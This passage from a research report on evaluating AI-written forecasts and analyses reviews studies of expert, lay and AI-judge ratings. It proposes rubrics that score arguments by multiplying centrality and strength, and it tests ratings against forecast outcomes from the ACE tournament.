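There seems to be no experiment in which subject experts, practised forecasters and laypeople all rate the same AI-written forecasts or policy analyses, including the reasoning. Such an experiment would be the most useful evidence for choosing raters.

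The nearest substitute is a survey by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts generally thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups' views were closer on topics like medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI than on topics like AI deciding legal cases.

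Participants saw only statements, without supporting arguments, so the survey can't show which group is better at spotting a weak argument. It also doesn't show which group's probabilities were more accurate. AI researchers are experts on the technology but not necessarily on the labour market, and they may have a professional interest in expecting AI to succeed.

### Gaps measured on other kinds of text

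Researchers have compared expert and lay ratings more carefully for other kinds of text than for forecasts. The studies below use those other texts, so they show what can go wrong with a panel of raters but not how often it happens in forecasting.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Narayanan had an AI judge do the same. Averaged over the four qualities, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. A developer could therefore describe the same judge as fairly well validated or as useless, depending on which panel it was compared with.

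One crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, which suggests they weren't clicking at random. But the crowdworkers' average correlated with the experts' average at no more than 0.07 on any of the four qualities. The article being summarised explained 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores. The system that wrote the summary explained only about 1%, no more than chance would produce, so the crowd's scores were no help in choosing the best of the 16 systems. In the experts' scores, the system explained 18% to 34% of the variation.

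A lay panel rating forecasts might likewise respond to how interesting the question is and overlook the quality of the rationale, but nobody has tested this. Narayanan also doesn't establish that the experts were right, or why the panels differed. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts had seen each other's scores before their second round of rating.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied AI replies to people who had posted about their troubles online. Two clinically trained raters and 94 laypeople looked for three behaviours in the replies: comforting the poster, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the poster's own account of who or what was to blame. About three laypeople rated each reply.

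In 18 of the 30 cases (60%) where both trained raters found a form of endorsement, a majority of the laypeople found it too. The laypeople detected 86% of the comforting behaviours. When the trained raters agreed that endorsement was absent, the laypeople agreed 86% of the time, so their main mistake was missing endorsement. They also found replies in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement and less reframing.

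The trained raters also had trouble with endorsement, so this is weaker evidence for expertise than it looks. Their kappa was .80 for comfort but only .40 for endorsement. The 60% comes from only the 30 cases where the two agreed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

Expert and lay ratings sometimes agree. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowdworkers' average ratings of the truthfulness of public statements tended to rise with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. This may be because raters can look up a statement about the past, but not a forecast or a subtle feature of a reply.

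### Error or a difference of values

When experts and laypeople disagree, sometimes the laypeople have made a mistake. If a lay rater gives the mineral Y rationale a high score because she doesn't know what the licensing law covers, the lawyer can correct her.

Experts also disagree with one another, often in a consistent direction. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health. The ratings of the strictest and most lenient experts differed by about 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap. The strictest expert gave more weight to cultural context and to engaging with the patient. The researchers conclude that the three experts were applying different frameworks, because random errors would not have consistently gone in one direction.

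Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, similarly argue that disagreement can reflect real diversity in professional judgement. They tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to AI-written business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the information used to edit the model made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on standards they couldn't put into words. As the researchers acknowledge, the experts may also have scored inconsistently and come up with their criteria afterwards.

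Consistency can't show which explanation is right, so it is more useful to ask what is being rated. Whether X will restrict exports is a question of fact. If one group puts the chance at 20% and another at 70%, their forecasts will eventually receive different scores. How bad a restriction would be depends partly on values, so a car worker and a miner in X could agree on every consequence and still rate the restriction's severity differently.

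In practice, raters mix the two kinds of judgement. The three mental-health experts scored the likelihood and severity of harm separately, but the scores correlated at .91, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Brauner and colleagues found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a development's overall value, which looks more like a difference in values. The groups' different estimates of likelihood still can't both be accurate, whatever their attitudes to risk. Experts and superforecasters disagree widely about existential risk, and no outcome is available to show who is closer.

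An easy way to separate factual errors from differences in values is to show raters the other group's reasons and ask them to score the text again. If the lay rater lowers her score after learning what the licensing law covers, the disagreement came from a factual error. If she still objects to a stockpile because taxpayers would be paying to protect car makers, more expertise won't change her mind. The results should then report her score separately, because averaging it with the lawyer's would hide both.

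### Which raters to choose

For forecasts that will resolve, practised forecasters are the best first choice for judging whether the evidence supports the probability, and they should be selected on their own scored records. This recommendation rests on Tetlock's findings about forecasting. The direct evidence on forecasters' ratings is less encouraging, because in the ACE tournament those ratings were only weakly related to accuracy. At least one subject expert should check the facts, preferably before the forecasters give their scores, so that a mistake about a licensing law, for example, doesn't affect the whole panel's scores. Job titles, confidence and media appearances are poor grounds for choosing either forecasters or experts.

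For policy analyses, subject experts from more than one field should judge whether the policy would work as described. For the stockpile, a trade economist and someone who has run a public reserve would probably catch different mistakes. Members of the public, including those who would bear the costs, should say how much the consequences matter to them. Barnett and colleagues' results are a reason not to ask the public whether the policy would work, because readers may accept the outcome the story describes.

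Specialists are useful for rejecting weak causal links in scenarios and lists of risks, and for naming what is missing. People with direct experience of the situation should also contribute ideas, and their plain wording shouldn't count against them. Practised forecasters can help with any part that has a deadline and a clear outcome.

**Texts for a general audience.** Only members of that audience can show whether they understand a text and how it affects them.

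Lay panels also need to be larger. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In Chi and colleagues' study, the reliability of a single lay rater was .29 for comfort and .08 for endorsement. Reaching .80, a common target, would take about 10 raters for comfort and 46 for endorsement. Adding raters averages out random differences between them, but not errors they all share. The average rating of the five crowdworkers in Narayanan's data had a reliability of about .83 but was almost unrelated to the experts' average.

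It is therefore worth having both the cheaper and the more expert raters score the same hundred or so texts, and keeping the two sets of scores separate, before paying for thousands of ratings from the cheaper panel. For comparing models, Narayanan suggests checking how much of the variation in each panel's scores depends on which model wrote the text. If almost none does, that panel can't help to choose between the models, even if its members agree closely with each other.

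## Writing the scoring guide

Even two raters with the same background can disagree about what counts as good reasoning. One might excuse the mistake about the licensing law in the mineral Y rationale because the base rate is sound, and the other might not. A rubric settles such questions in advance. Its writer must decide whether raters give one overall score or several separate ones.

### One score or several

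A single score is quick to give, and raters can use it to reward or punish things the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. But it doesn't show the rater's reasons. A 2 out of 5 might mean that the rater found a factual error, thought a base rate was missing or disliked the style. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, treats this as the basic weakness of overall scoring.

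Separate scores are more informative only if raters judge each quality separately. A good general impression often raises every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of second-language writing, where the marks for different aspects of a text closely followed the overall mark. When language models gave only an overall mark, it sometimes matched the human marks for a particular aspect better than the models' own marks for that aspect did. Some of the correlation between marks probably reflects real ability, since people who write well in one way tend to write well in others.

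One remedy is to score a single criterion at a time, as the AI judges do by default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026). Long lists of criteria also seem to make AI judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues describe a chatbot that told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against all 57 rules in a set. In every model tested, the inconsistency grew with the number of rules.

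On the other hand, the survey cites Zhang (2026), which found that when a task requires completeness, AI judges do better if they see the whole of a detailed rubric at once. A judge who looks at one piece at a time can easily overlook something missing from the whole. For forecasts, a sensible compromise is to score a few criteria one by one and then reread the whole text for omissions.

Raters also need to know what each number means. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve AI judges on student essays marked from 0 to 1,000, and the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points. Their correlations with the reference marks were all between .47 and .56, so the correlations alone would not have shown this difference. Paraphrasing the rubric also changed which judges were harshest, much more in English than in Portuguese.

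### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), posted in July 2026, has the most carefully documented rubric for arguments. It studies "conceptual" questions, which have no accessible correct answer and no agreed method for finding one, but which people can still make progress on by arguing. Most of philosophy fits this description, and the team's announcement of an early version, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, also counts forecasts of the far future. The 2050 scenario about a cartel is probably conceptual in this sense, but the mineral Y question isn't, because it will resolve.

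The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts, which the researchers call positions. The topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated almost all of the critiques, and five other people rated smaller shares. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

The researchers rate critiques because they think people can agree on whether an argument is good without agreeing on the conclusion. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall, and says she is discussing only finite cases. Bob objects that the theory breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. People who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can still agree that Bob's objection is nearly irrelevant.

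This is also why they rate arguments in context. "X's largest customer has a long supply contract" would be a good objection to a forecast that ignored the contract, but it is a poor one to the original mineral Y rationale, which already gives the contract as a reason not to go much above 30%. The researchers call this point "priced in".

### Why centrality and strength are multiplied

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on these qualities:

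- **Centrality:** how much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique succeeds in refuting those claims.
- **Correctness:** what proportion of the critique is true.
- **Clarity:** whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument.
- **Single issue:** whether the critique sticks to one point.
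- **Overall:** how good the critique is, all things considered.

Several definitions keep audience resonance from affecting the scores. A dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity, although few people would enjoy reading it. "X is wrong" and "X may be wrong" get the same strength score if the reasons are the same, so a confident tone doesn't raise the score. Appeals to authority don't raise the strength score either.

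That last rule needs changing for forecasts. "Most philosophers reject this" is a weak argument about ethics, but a statement by X's mining minister about next year's export policy is evidence of what X will do.

Centrality is the share of an argument's effect on a reader's belief that comes from the claims a critique attacks. A centrality of 0.5 means those claims account for half of the change in the reader's probability. Strength is the share of those claims' support that the critique removes. Multiplying the two gives the share of the whole argument that the critique refutes.

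For example, suppose the original rationale moves the forecast from 20% to 30%, and the election and the licensing law account for five points each. The mining lawyer objects that the law covers permits to dig, not exports. Her objection has a centrality of 0.5 and, because she is right, a strength of 1. The product is 0.5, so the forecast should lose half of its ten-point rise and fall to 25%. Another critic attacks the whole rise by saying that X's government is unpredictable. His objection has a centrality of 1 but a strength of only about 0.1, so the forecast should fall to 29%. Correctly pointing out a spelling mistake has a strength of 1 but a centrality of 0, so it should not change the forecast. Averaging the two scores instead of multiplying them would give the spelling correction 0.5.

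Multiplication also solves the problem that critics rarely say exactly what they are attacking, which Cooper and Oesterheld's team met constantly. Suppose a critic writes, "The rationale ignores X's tax treaty with its neighbour, which is crucial." The rationale does ignore the treaty, but the treaty hardly matters. One rater reads this as a failed attack on the whole forecast and gives a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another reads it as the small point that the treaty is missing and gives a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. The raters agree about how much damage the critique does, and both products are 0.1.

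So each rater's centrality score should be multiplied by their strength score before the results are averaged across raters. Averaging first would give 0.55 for both centrality and strength, and a product of about 0.30, three times the product of either rater's own scores.

Adding bad arguments to a good one lowers a critique's correctness score but not this product. If nine-tenths of a critique is wrong and the rest is a sound refutation, the product is the same as for the refutation alone. Raters start the overall score from the product and then adjust it. Insight and good writing might raise a 0.5 to 0.6, while a perfect refutation surrounded by waffle and mistakes might get only 0.5.

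### The Aunt Dahlia critique

One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One plausible but mistaken critique is that the argument is valid but doesn't start from facts alone, because its first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, so even someone who thinks she is wrong about everything could accept it. A better critique in the dataset places the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which is that all her beliefs are true. This implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

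Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken one:

| Score | Mistaken critique: experts | Mistaken critique: Claude Opus 4 | Better critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The separate scores show that the model agreed with the experts about what the critique was attacking but misjudged whether the attack succeeded. In its written reasoning, the model noted that the premise describes a belief, but still said that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim and praised the critique's precision.

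The model went through every criterion in the rubric in order and still got the important ones wrong. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of its largest mistakes but of a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few rated examples beforehand made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

### Human agreement before and after discussion

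The researchers picked 52 critiques at random to see how far people could agree. Four researchers rated all 52, and two others rated some. They worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing the differences. They agreed to change a score only if someone raised a point about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed.

The measure of disagreement is a weighted average of the gaps between two sets of scores. Half of the weight goes to the overall score, a fifth to the product of centrality and strength, and the rest to the other criteria. A result of 0.1 means the scores differ by about a tenth of the scale.

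The raters' first scores differed from the group's average final score by 0.081 to 0.127, depending on the rater. After discussion, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5, the best AI judge tested, differed from the same average by 0.169. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because each person's final scores are part of the average.

Cooper also rechecked most of her own scores before the discussion, and this alone reduced her difference from 0.123 to 0.077. Most of her improvement therefore seems to have come from rechecking rather than from the meetings. She could see AI judges' scores while she did this but thought they helped little. A small team may be able to replace many hours of discussion by asking raters to recheck their own scores.

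Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the texts differently or had different views of how much detail a critique needs. Raters often disagreed about correctness because someone had misjudged by eye what proportion of the claims was true, and these disagreements were easy to settle. In the end, nearly all the large gaps shrank to 0.3 or less. Raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique although they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. The researchers had hoped for this kind of agreement when they chose to rate arguments, but this is only one example.

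The raters still disagreed widely in three cases. In one, they found each other's readings of the text implausible. In another, the disagreement depended on whether a person born without legs seems as unfree as someone whose government removed their legs. The last concerned a proposal to relocate households until every district had the same ethnic mix. A critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live, and the raters couldn't agree on how far the proposal had already accounted for this. Their overall scores for that critique ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

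A gap of 0.3 is still almost a third of the scale. The researchers found strength harder to score precisely in the middle of the scale than near the ends, and occasionally they could find no concrete reason for a difference smaller than 0.3 there. A score of 0.55 may therefore be less exact than it looks, and using coarser steps in the middle would probably lose little information. The raters were colleagues working on a shared project, and they acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more about basic intuitions.

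### How AI judges compared with the main rater

To rank AI judges, the researchers took pairs of critiques of the same position and checked whether each judge put them in the same order as Cooper. A wrong order costs the difference between her two scores. If she gave 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them costs only 0.02, while confusing an excellent critique with a terrible one costs almost 1. A tie costs half as much as a reversal. The table gives the average cost for some of the judges, over 856 pairs:

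| Judge | Average ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so the top three are not clearly different. Newer and larger models generally did better, and GPT-5's error was less than half that of random scoring. The judges were worse at giving absolute scores. By mean squared error, only a few of the leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average overall score, a little over 0.3. A judge can therefore be useful for choosing the better of two critiques even if an absolute score from it, such as 0.9, means very little.

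Judges may also have scored well partly by recognising who wrote each critique. The model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong.

Extended reasoning, in which a model has been trained to work through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without it. The error fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and it never changed by more than 0.015. Their best guess is that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over. The result doesn't show that judges do just as well when they answer immediately, because the standard prompt told every model to think step by step, and even the models without extended reasoning wrote some reasoning down.

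All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned in writing and 0.065 when it gave only a number. Both are lower than GPT-5's 0.080, but they come from a small test on different items, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The dataset has also grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 60% of an index that also covers logical consistency and decision theory. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on the arguments part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 on this part, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best models were well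 below that but improving steadily. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, against an estimated maximum of 91.

Weaker judges still often make the Aunt Dahlia kind of mistake. On one set of test items in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Qwen 3.6-27B gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It scored 10% of equally bad human-written critiques that high. After the researchers trained the model on expert ratings, it gave no such critique a score that high. Most of the improvement remained when they reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise certain phrases. The 29% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary text, because the dataset's builders deliberately included some critiques that AI judges overrate.

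The leniency also appears outside this dataset. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), language models proposed counterexamples to definitions of philosophical concepts, and an AI judge accepted about twice as many of them as expert humans did.

### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can contain only what its writer can put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much rubrics leave out for this reason. They collected 2.8 million texts with records of people's actual choices, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code a project adopted and which stories readers upvoted.

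For each of 42 tasks, researchers built three models to predict people's choices. The first used only computer programs, which can check, for example, whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, like those in a rubric, which a language model scored. The third was trained directly on the texts and the choices, so it could also pick up patterns that nobody had described. The researchers call the difference between the second and third models the articulability gap.

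Each model's score is how often it ranked a text people preferred above one they had passed over, where 0.5 is guessing. For upvoted stories, the rubric's programs and written criteria together scored 0.665, and the full model scored 0.792. The rubric therefore achieved (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or about 57%, of the full model's improvement over guessing.

The estimated share that can be written down is 85% or more in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, although in some coding tasks as much as 28% could not be. The estimate is between 61% and 85% for humour, creative writing and peer review. Programs alone captured 13% to 80%, depending on the task.

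Longer rubrics didn't close the gap. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score only from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that even an endless search would reach only 0.668. Better prompts and stronger judges also added little.

None of the tasks involved forecasts, and preference isn't the same as soundness. In mathematics, programs that checked the correctness of formulas and proofs barely predicted which answers people accepted online. When two annotators looked at texts that scored well with the full model but poorly with the rubric, they often noticed clear writing, a surprising twist or a new idea. Clarity and novelty could matter in a forecast, but a twist mostly helps a text resonate with its audience. A rubric for methodological quality shouldn't predict everything readers like.

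Experts' selections of the best work were the easiest to put into words, and popular votes were the hardest. In peer review, written criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes and 58% of what it could predict about citations. When the two models chose different papers, the full model's choice was the more highly cited one 4.4 times as often as the other model's. Spangher and colleagues rule out several explanations for the gap other than tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but can't state, but they don't claim that tacit knowledge explains all of it.

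They also looked at what happens when someone selects texts by a rubric. In pools of mostly AI-written answers, the rubric's highest-scoring answer landed at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking, while the full model's top answer landed at about the 70th percentile of the rubric's. So selecting by written criteria seems to lose some unstated preference, and this loss is larger than the loss from selecting by the full model. No people rated these answers, so both models could be wrong about them.

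For forecasts, an organisation could measure how far its rubric scores differ from raters' overall scores, given without the rubric, by collecting both for the same few hundred texts. Where they differ, it can wait for the questions to resolve and check whether the overall scores helped predict accuracy beyond what the rubric scores did. If so, the raters were noticing something sound that the rubric had missed; otherwise, they may have been responding to style.

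Adding rules may not be the best way to fix such a gap. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### A short rubric for forecasts

The rubric below has four criteria, compared with the sixty Explanation Quality Markers. Nobody has tested it, so anyone who uses it should try it on a small batch first.

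| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No base rate or other starting point | Gives one, but not the cases behind it | Gives one that a reader could check |
| Evidence | Nothing that bears on the outcome | Some relevant evidence, but thin or partly wrong | Specific, relevant and correct as far as the rater can tell |
| Reasons against | None | Mentions at least one | Explains how much the strongest one matters |
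| Fit | The probability doesn't follow | The direction follows, but not the size | Both the direction and the rough size follow |

After scoring these one at a time, the rater rereads the text and writes down the strongest objection to it, including anything important that is missing. The rater then estimates what probability the reasoning would support if the objection were right. This estimate serves the same purpose as multiplying centrality by strength, but it is a probability, like the forecast.

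Next, the rater gives an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well the reasoning supports the stated probability, whether or not the rater agrees with that probability. A 1 means almost no support, a 3 means the direction is reasonable but a serious objection stands, and a 5 means close support with no serious objection. Finally, the rater scores how convincing the text is, and this score is not combined with any other.

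The invented rater who compared the three mineral Y answers earlier, before hearing from the lawyer, might fill in the form like this:

| Score | Original (30%) | Rewrite (30%) | Job advertisements (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Evidence | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reasons against | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Overall (1 to 5) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| How convincing (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

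The original and the job-advertisement answer both mention a 20% base rate without naming the countries it is based on. The original also mentions the supply contract, but doesn't explain how much it matters or why the election and the law add ten percentage points rather than five. The rewrite gets one point for evidence because officials may know something, even if their confidence proves nothing.

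The 70% answer gets full marks for fit because the customs agency advertised for inspectors before both earlier restrictions. The strongest objection is that the answer leaves out how often the agency advertised without a restriction following, which a researcher could look up in an afternoon. If that had happened twice, restrictions would have followed only two of four advertisements, and a forecast nearer 50% would fit better.

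When the lawyer explains what the licensing law covers, the rater lowers the original's evidence score from 2 to 1 and its overall score from 4 to 3, and notes that the remaining reasoning supports about 25%. The form should also keep the earlier scores, as Cooper and colleagues' dataset does, so that anyone can later see how much the correction changed them.

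## Testing human ratings against what happened

A good scoring guide makes ratings more consistent, but only comparing forecasts with outcomes can show whether highly rated forecasts are more accurate than poorly rated ones.

### Setting up the test

Suppose an organisation has several forecasts on each of 100 questions, and every forecast comes with a rationale. It records each stated probability and the crowd's forecast at the same moment. Raters then score the rationales before any of the questions resolve, because people who know an outcome tend to think better of the reasoning that predicted it. A rater who knew that X had restricted exports of mineral Y would probably admire the 70% forecast based on job advertisements, but might call the same reasoning reckless if they knew that X had not restricted them.

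After the questions resolve, the organisation correlates each rationale's average rating with its forecast's accuracy relative to the crowd (the crowd's Brier score minus the forecast's). Raw Brier scores could be misleading because they also depend on how hard the question is. If raters enjoy reading about elections, and elections are easy to forecast, higher ratings will correlate with better raw Brier scores even if no rater can tell a good rationale from a bad one about the same election.

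The organisation also has to decide whether raters see the forecast's probability. Raters who see it may reward forecasts close to their own, but raters who don't see it can't judge whether the reasoning fits the number, which is one of the four criteria in the short rubric for forecasts. The organisation could ask for one rating before revealing the probability and another afterwards.

### How much luck a single result contains

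Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that X will hold its spring election on time, while the crowd gives 60%. If the election goes ahead, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.04 and the crowd's is 0.16, so the forecaster gains 0.12. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36, and the forecaster loses 0.28. What happens on average depends on the true chance:

| True chance | Who is right | How often the forecaster beats the crowd | Forecaster's average result |
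|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | The forecaster | 80% of the time | 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = +0.04 |
| 60% | The crowd | 60% of the time | 0.6 × 0.12 − 0.4 × 0.28 = −0.04 |

A forecaster who wrongly departs from the crowd's forecast still beats it three times out of five, so one win is weak evidence of who reasoned better.

A perfect rater would always know which row a forecast belongs to. In a large collection of such forecasts, half from each row, that rater's scores would still correlate with the results at only about .22, because luck moves individual results much more than the 0.08 that separates the two averages. If every forecaster answered 20 such questions, always from the same row, the correlation between the rater's scores and the forecasters' average results would rise to about .71, even though the rater would be no better at judging than before.

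These figures depend on the invented numbers, but real forecasts show the same effect. In the ACE tournament, Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters' accuracy in one season correlated at .70 with their accuracy in the next, but at only .13 with the accuracy of a single forecast. A track record is among the best guides to forecasting skill, so it is fairer to compare ratings of single rationales with .13 than with a perfect correlation of 1.

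### Do highly rated tips improve readers' forecasts?

In the last season of ACE, forecasters on one platform could mark their explanations as potentially useful to others. Forecasters on a parallel platform saw these explanations as anonymous tips, rated them from 1 to 5 and could change their own forecasts straight away. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, compared three measures of each tip:

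- **Rating:** the average score readers gave it.
- **Influence:** how often readers changed their forecasts after reading it.
- **Benefit:** how often those changes made the forecasts more accurate.

For example, a reader who puts the chance of an export restriction at 20% might raise it to 30% after reading a tip. That change counts towards the tip's influence, but it counts in favour of the tip's benefit only if the restriction then happens.

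Across 8,498 tips, ratings correlated with influence at .45. Benefit could be calculated only for the 4,317 tips that led to at least one change, and it correlated with ratings at .01 and with influence at .06. So readers changed their forecasts more often after reading tips that they and others rated highly, but those changes were no more likely to be improvements.

The tips may still have done some good. If most changes were improvements whatever the tip's rating, the correlation would still be close to zero, and a highly rated tip would do more good in total because it persuaded more people. But the ratings could not have helped someone choosing between two tips to tell which would push readers in the right direction.

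Luck also lowers the .01 correlation, since many of the benefit scores depend on one reader's change of mind about one event, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Schwartz and colleagues trained a model to predict benefit from a tip's wording and tested it on 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. Its predictions correlated with benefit at .21. The text therefore contained some signs of which tips would help, and readers seem to have missed them or given them too little weight. The two correlations aren't exactly comparable, because the .01 comes from the larger and noisier set of tips.

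The researchers then looked for words associated with each measure, after adjusting for length. Highly rated tips mentioned news and articles and contained more numbers, quotation marks and parentheses. Tips that improved forecasts contained more negative words, such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions, such as "though" and "whereas". Tips that changed readers' minds without making them more accurate tended to mention dates and months.

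The negative words may come from tips that explain why something probably won't happen. Such tips would often correct a common mistake, since forecasters in Tetlock's research tended to overestimate the chance of change. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the conjunctions could be a sign that the writer had weighed one consideration against another. Neither feature proves that a particular text is well reasoned.

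### Do highly rated rationales come with accurate forecasts?

A tip can help its readers even if its writer's own forecast is poor. The mining lawyer, for example, could teach everyone what X's draft law covers and still give a bad probability. Karvetski and colleagues instead tested whether ratings predicted the accuracy of the writer's forecast. The two studies used largely the same ACE ratings, so they are not independent evidence about raters.

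The raters used CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist that the tournament team had developed to train forecasters. Its ten letters stand for practices such as looking for comparison classes, hunting for information, adjusting to new evidence, identifying the key players and allowing for unlikely "wildcard" events. The top rating was for texts that were extremely useful and showed great integration of the checklist. These are separate qualities, because a short text could give a reader the one fact that matters and use hardly any of the ten practices.

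The researchers kept rationales for yes-or-no questions if they had at least ten words and three ratings. This left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, on 87 questions. The average rating correlated with forecast-level accuracy at .07, about half the yardstick of .13. Ratings therefore accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in accuracy.

Disagreement between raters can't explain much of the weak correlation between ratings and accuracy. Their average kappa was only .24, but each rationale had about 11 ratings on average. If single raters correlate with each other at .33, the average of 11 ratings has a reliability of about .85. Even perfectly reliable ratings of the same kind would have correlated with accuracy at only about .08.

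The ratings were most informative about the worst rationales, so an organisation could have used them to discard those but not to pick out the best. When the researchers sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by rating, the lowest group's forecasts were worse than the crowd's by 0.10 on average, and the third-lowest group's by 0.05. Within the middle three groups, and within the top three, higher ratings did not come with significantly better forecasts.

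Ratings correlated much more strongly with accuracy when they were averaged over each forecaster's rationales. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, average ratings correlated with the forecasters' accuracy at .40, though with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from .25 to .53. The correlation was .36 among the 242 forecasters with at least five rated rationales and .26 among the 409 with at least one, as one would expect if averaging reduces the effect of luck.

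Some of the .40 may reflect diligence rather than reasoning. People who keep updating their forecasts tend to score better on the forecaster-level measure because it covers a question's whole lifetime, while the forecast-level measure covers only the first forecast that came with a rationale. In the season-to-season comparisons, the number of forecasts a person made per question correlated with forecaster-level accuracy at .52. If people who write useful rationales also update often, the ratings of their rationales will predict their overall accuracy even when a particular rationale doesn't indicate how accurate its own forecast is.

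### What raters gave too much or too little weight

The raters' preferences were much easier to predict than events. A statistical model using only a rationale's length and AI-scored reasoning patterns predicted its average rating with a correlation of .74.

Length was one of the strongest influences on ratings. Karvetski and colleagues measured it by the square root of the word count, which stops a few very long texts from dominating. It correlated with ratings at .62, but with forecast-level accuracy at −.03 in the rated rationales and almost exactly zero in the full set of 55,463. In earlier data from Schwartz and colleagues, length similarly predicted ratings at .59, influence at .24 and benefit at .02.

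Raters tended to prefer the kinds of reasoning that went with better forecasts. They gave higher ratings to rationales that were concrete, relied on verifiable facts or considered how much time was left. They gave lower ratings to vague generalities, gut feeling and one-sided use of evidence, all of which went with worse forecasts. Across all the patterns of reasoning, the correlation with ratings and the correlation with accuracy were moderately related, at .45.

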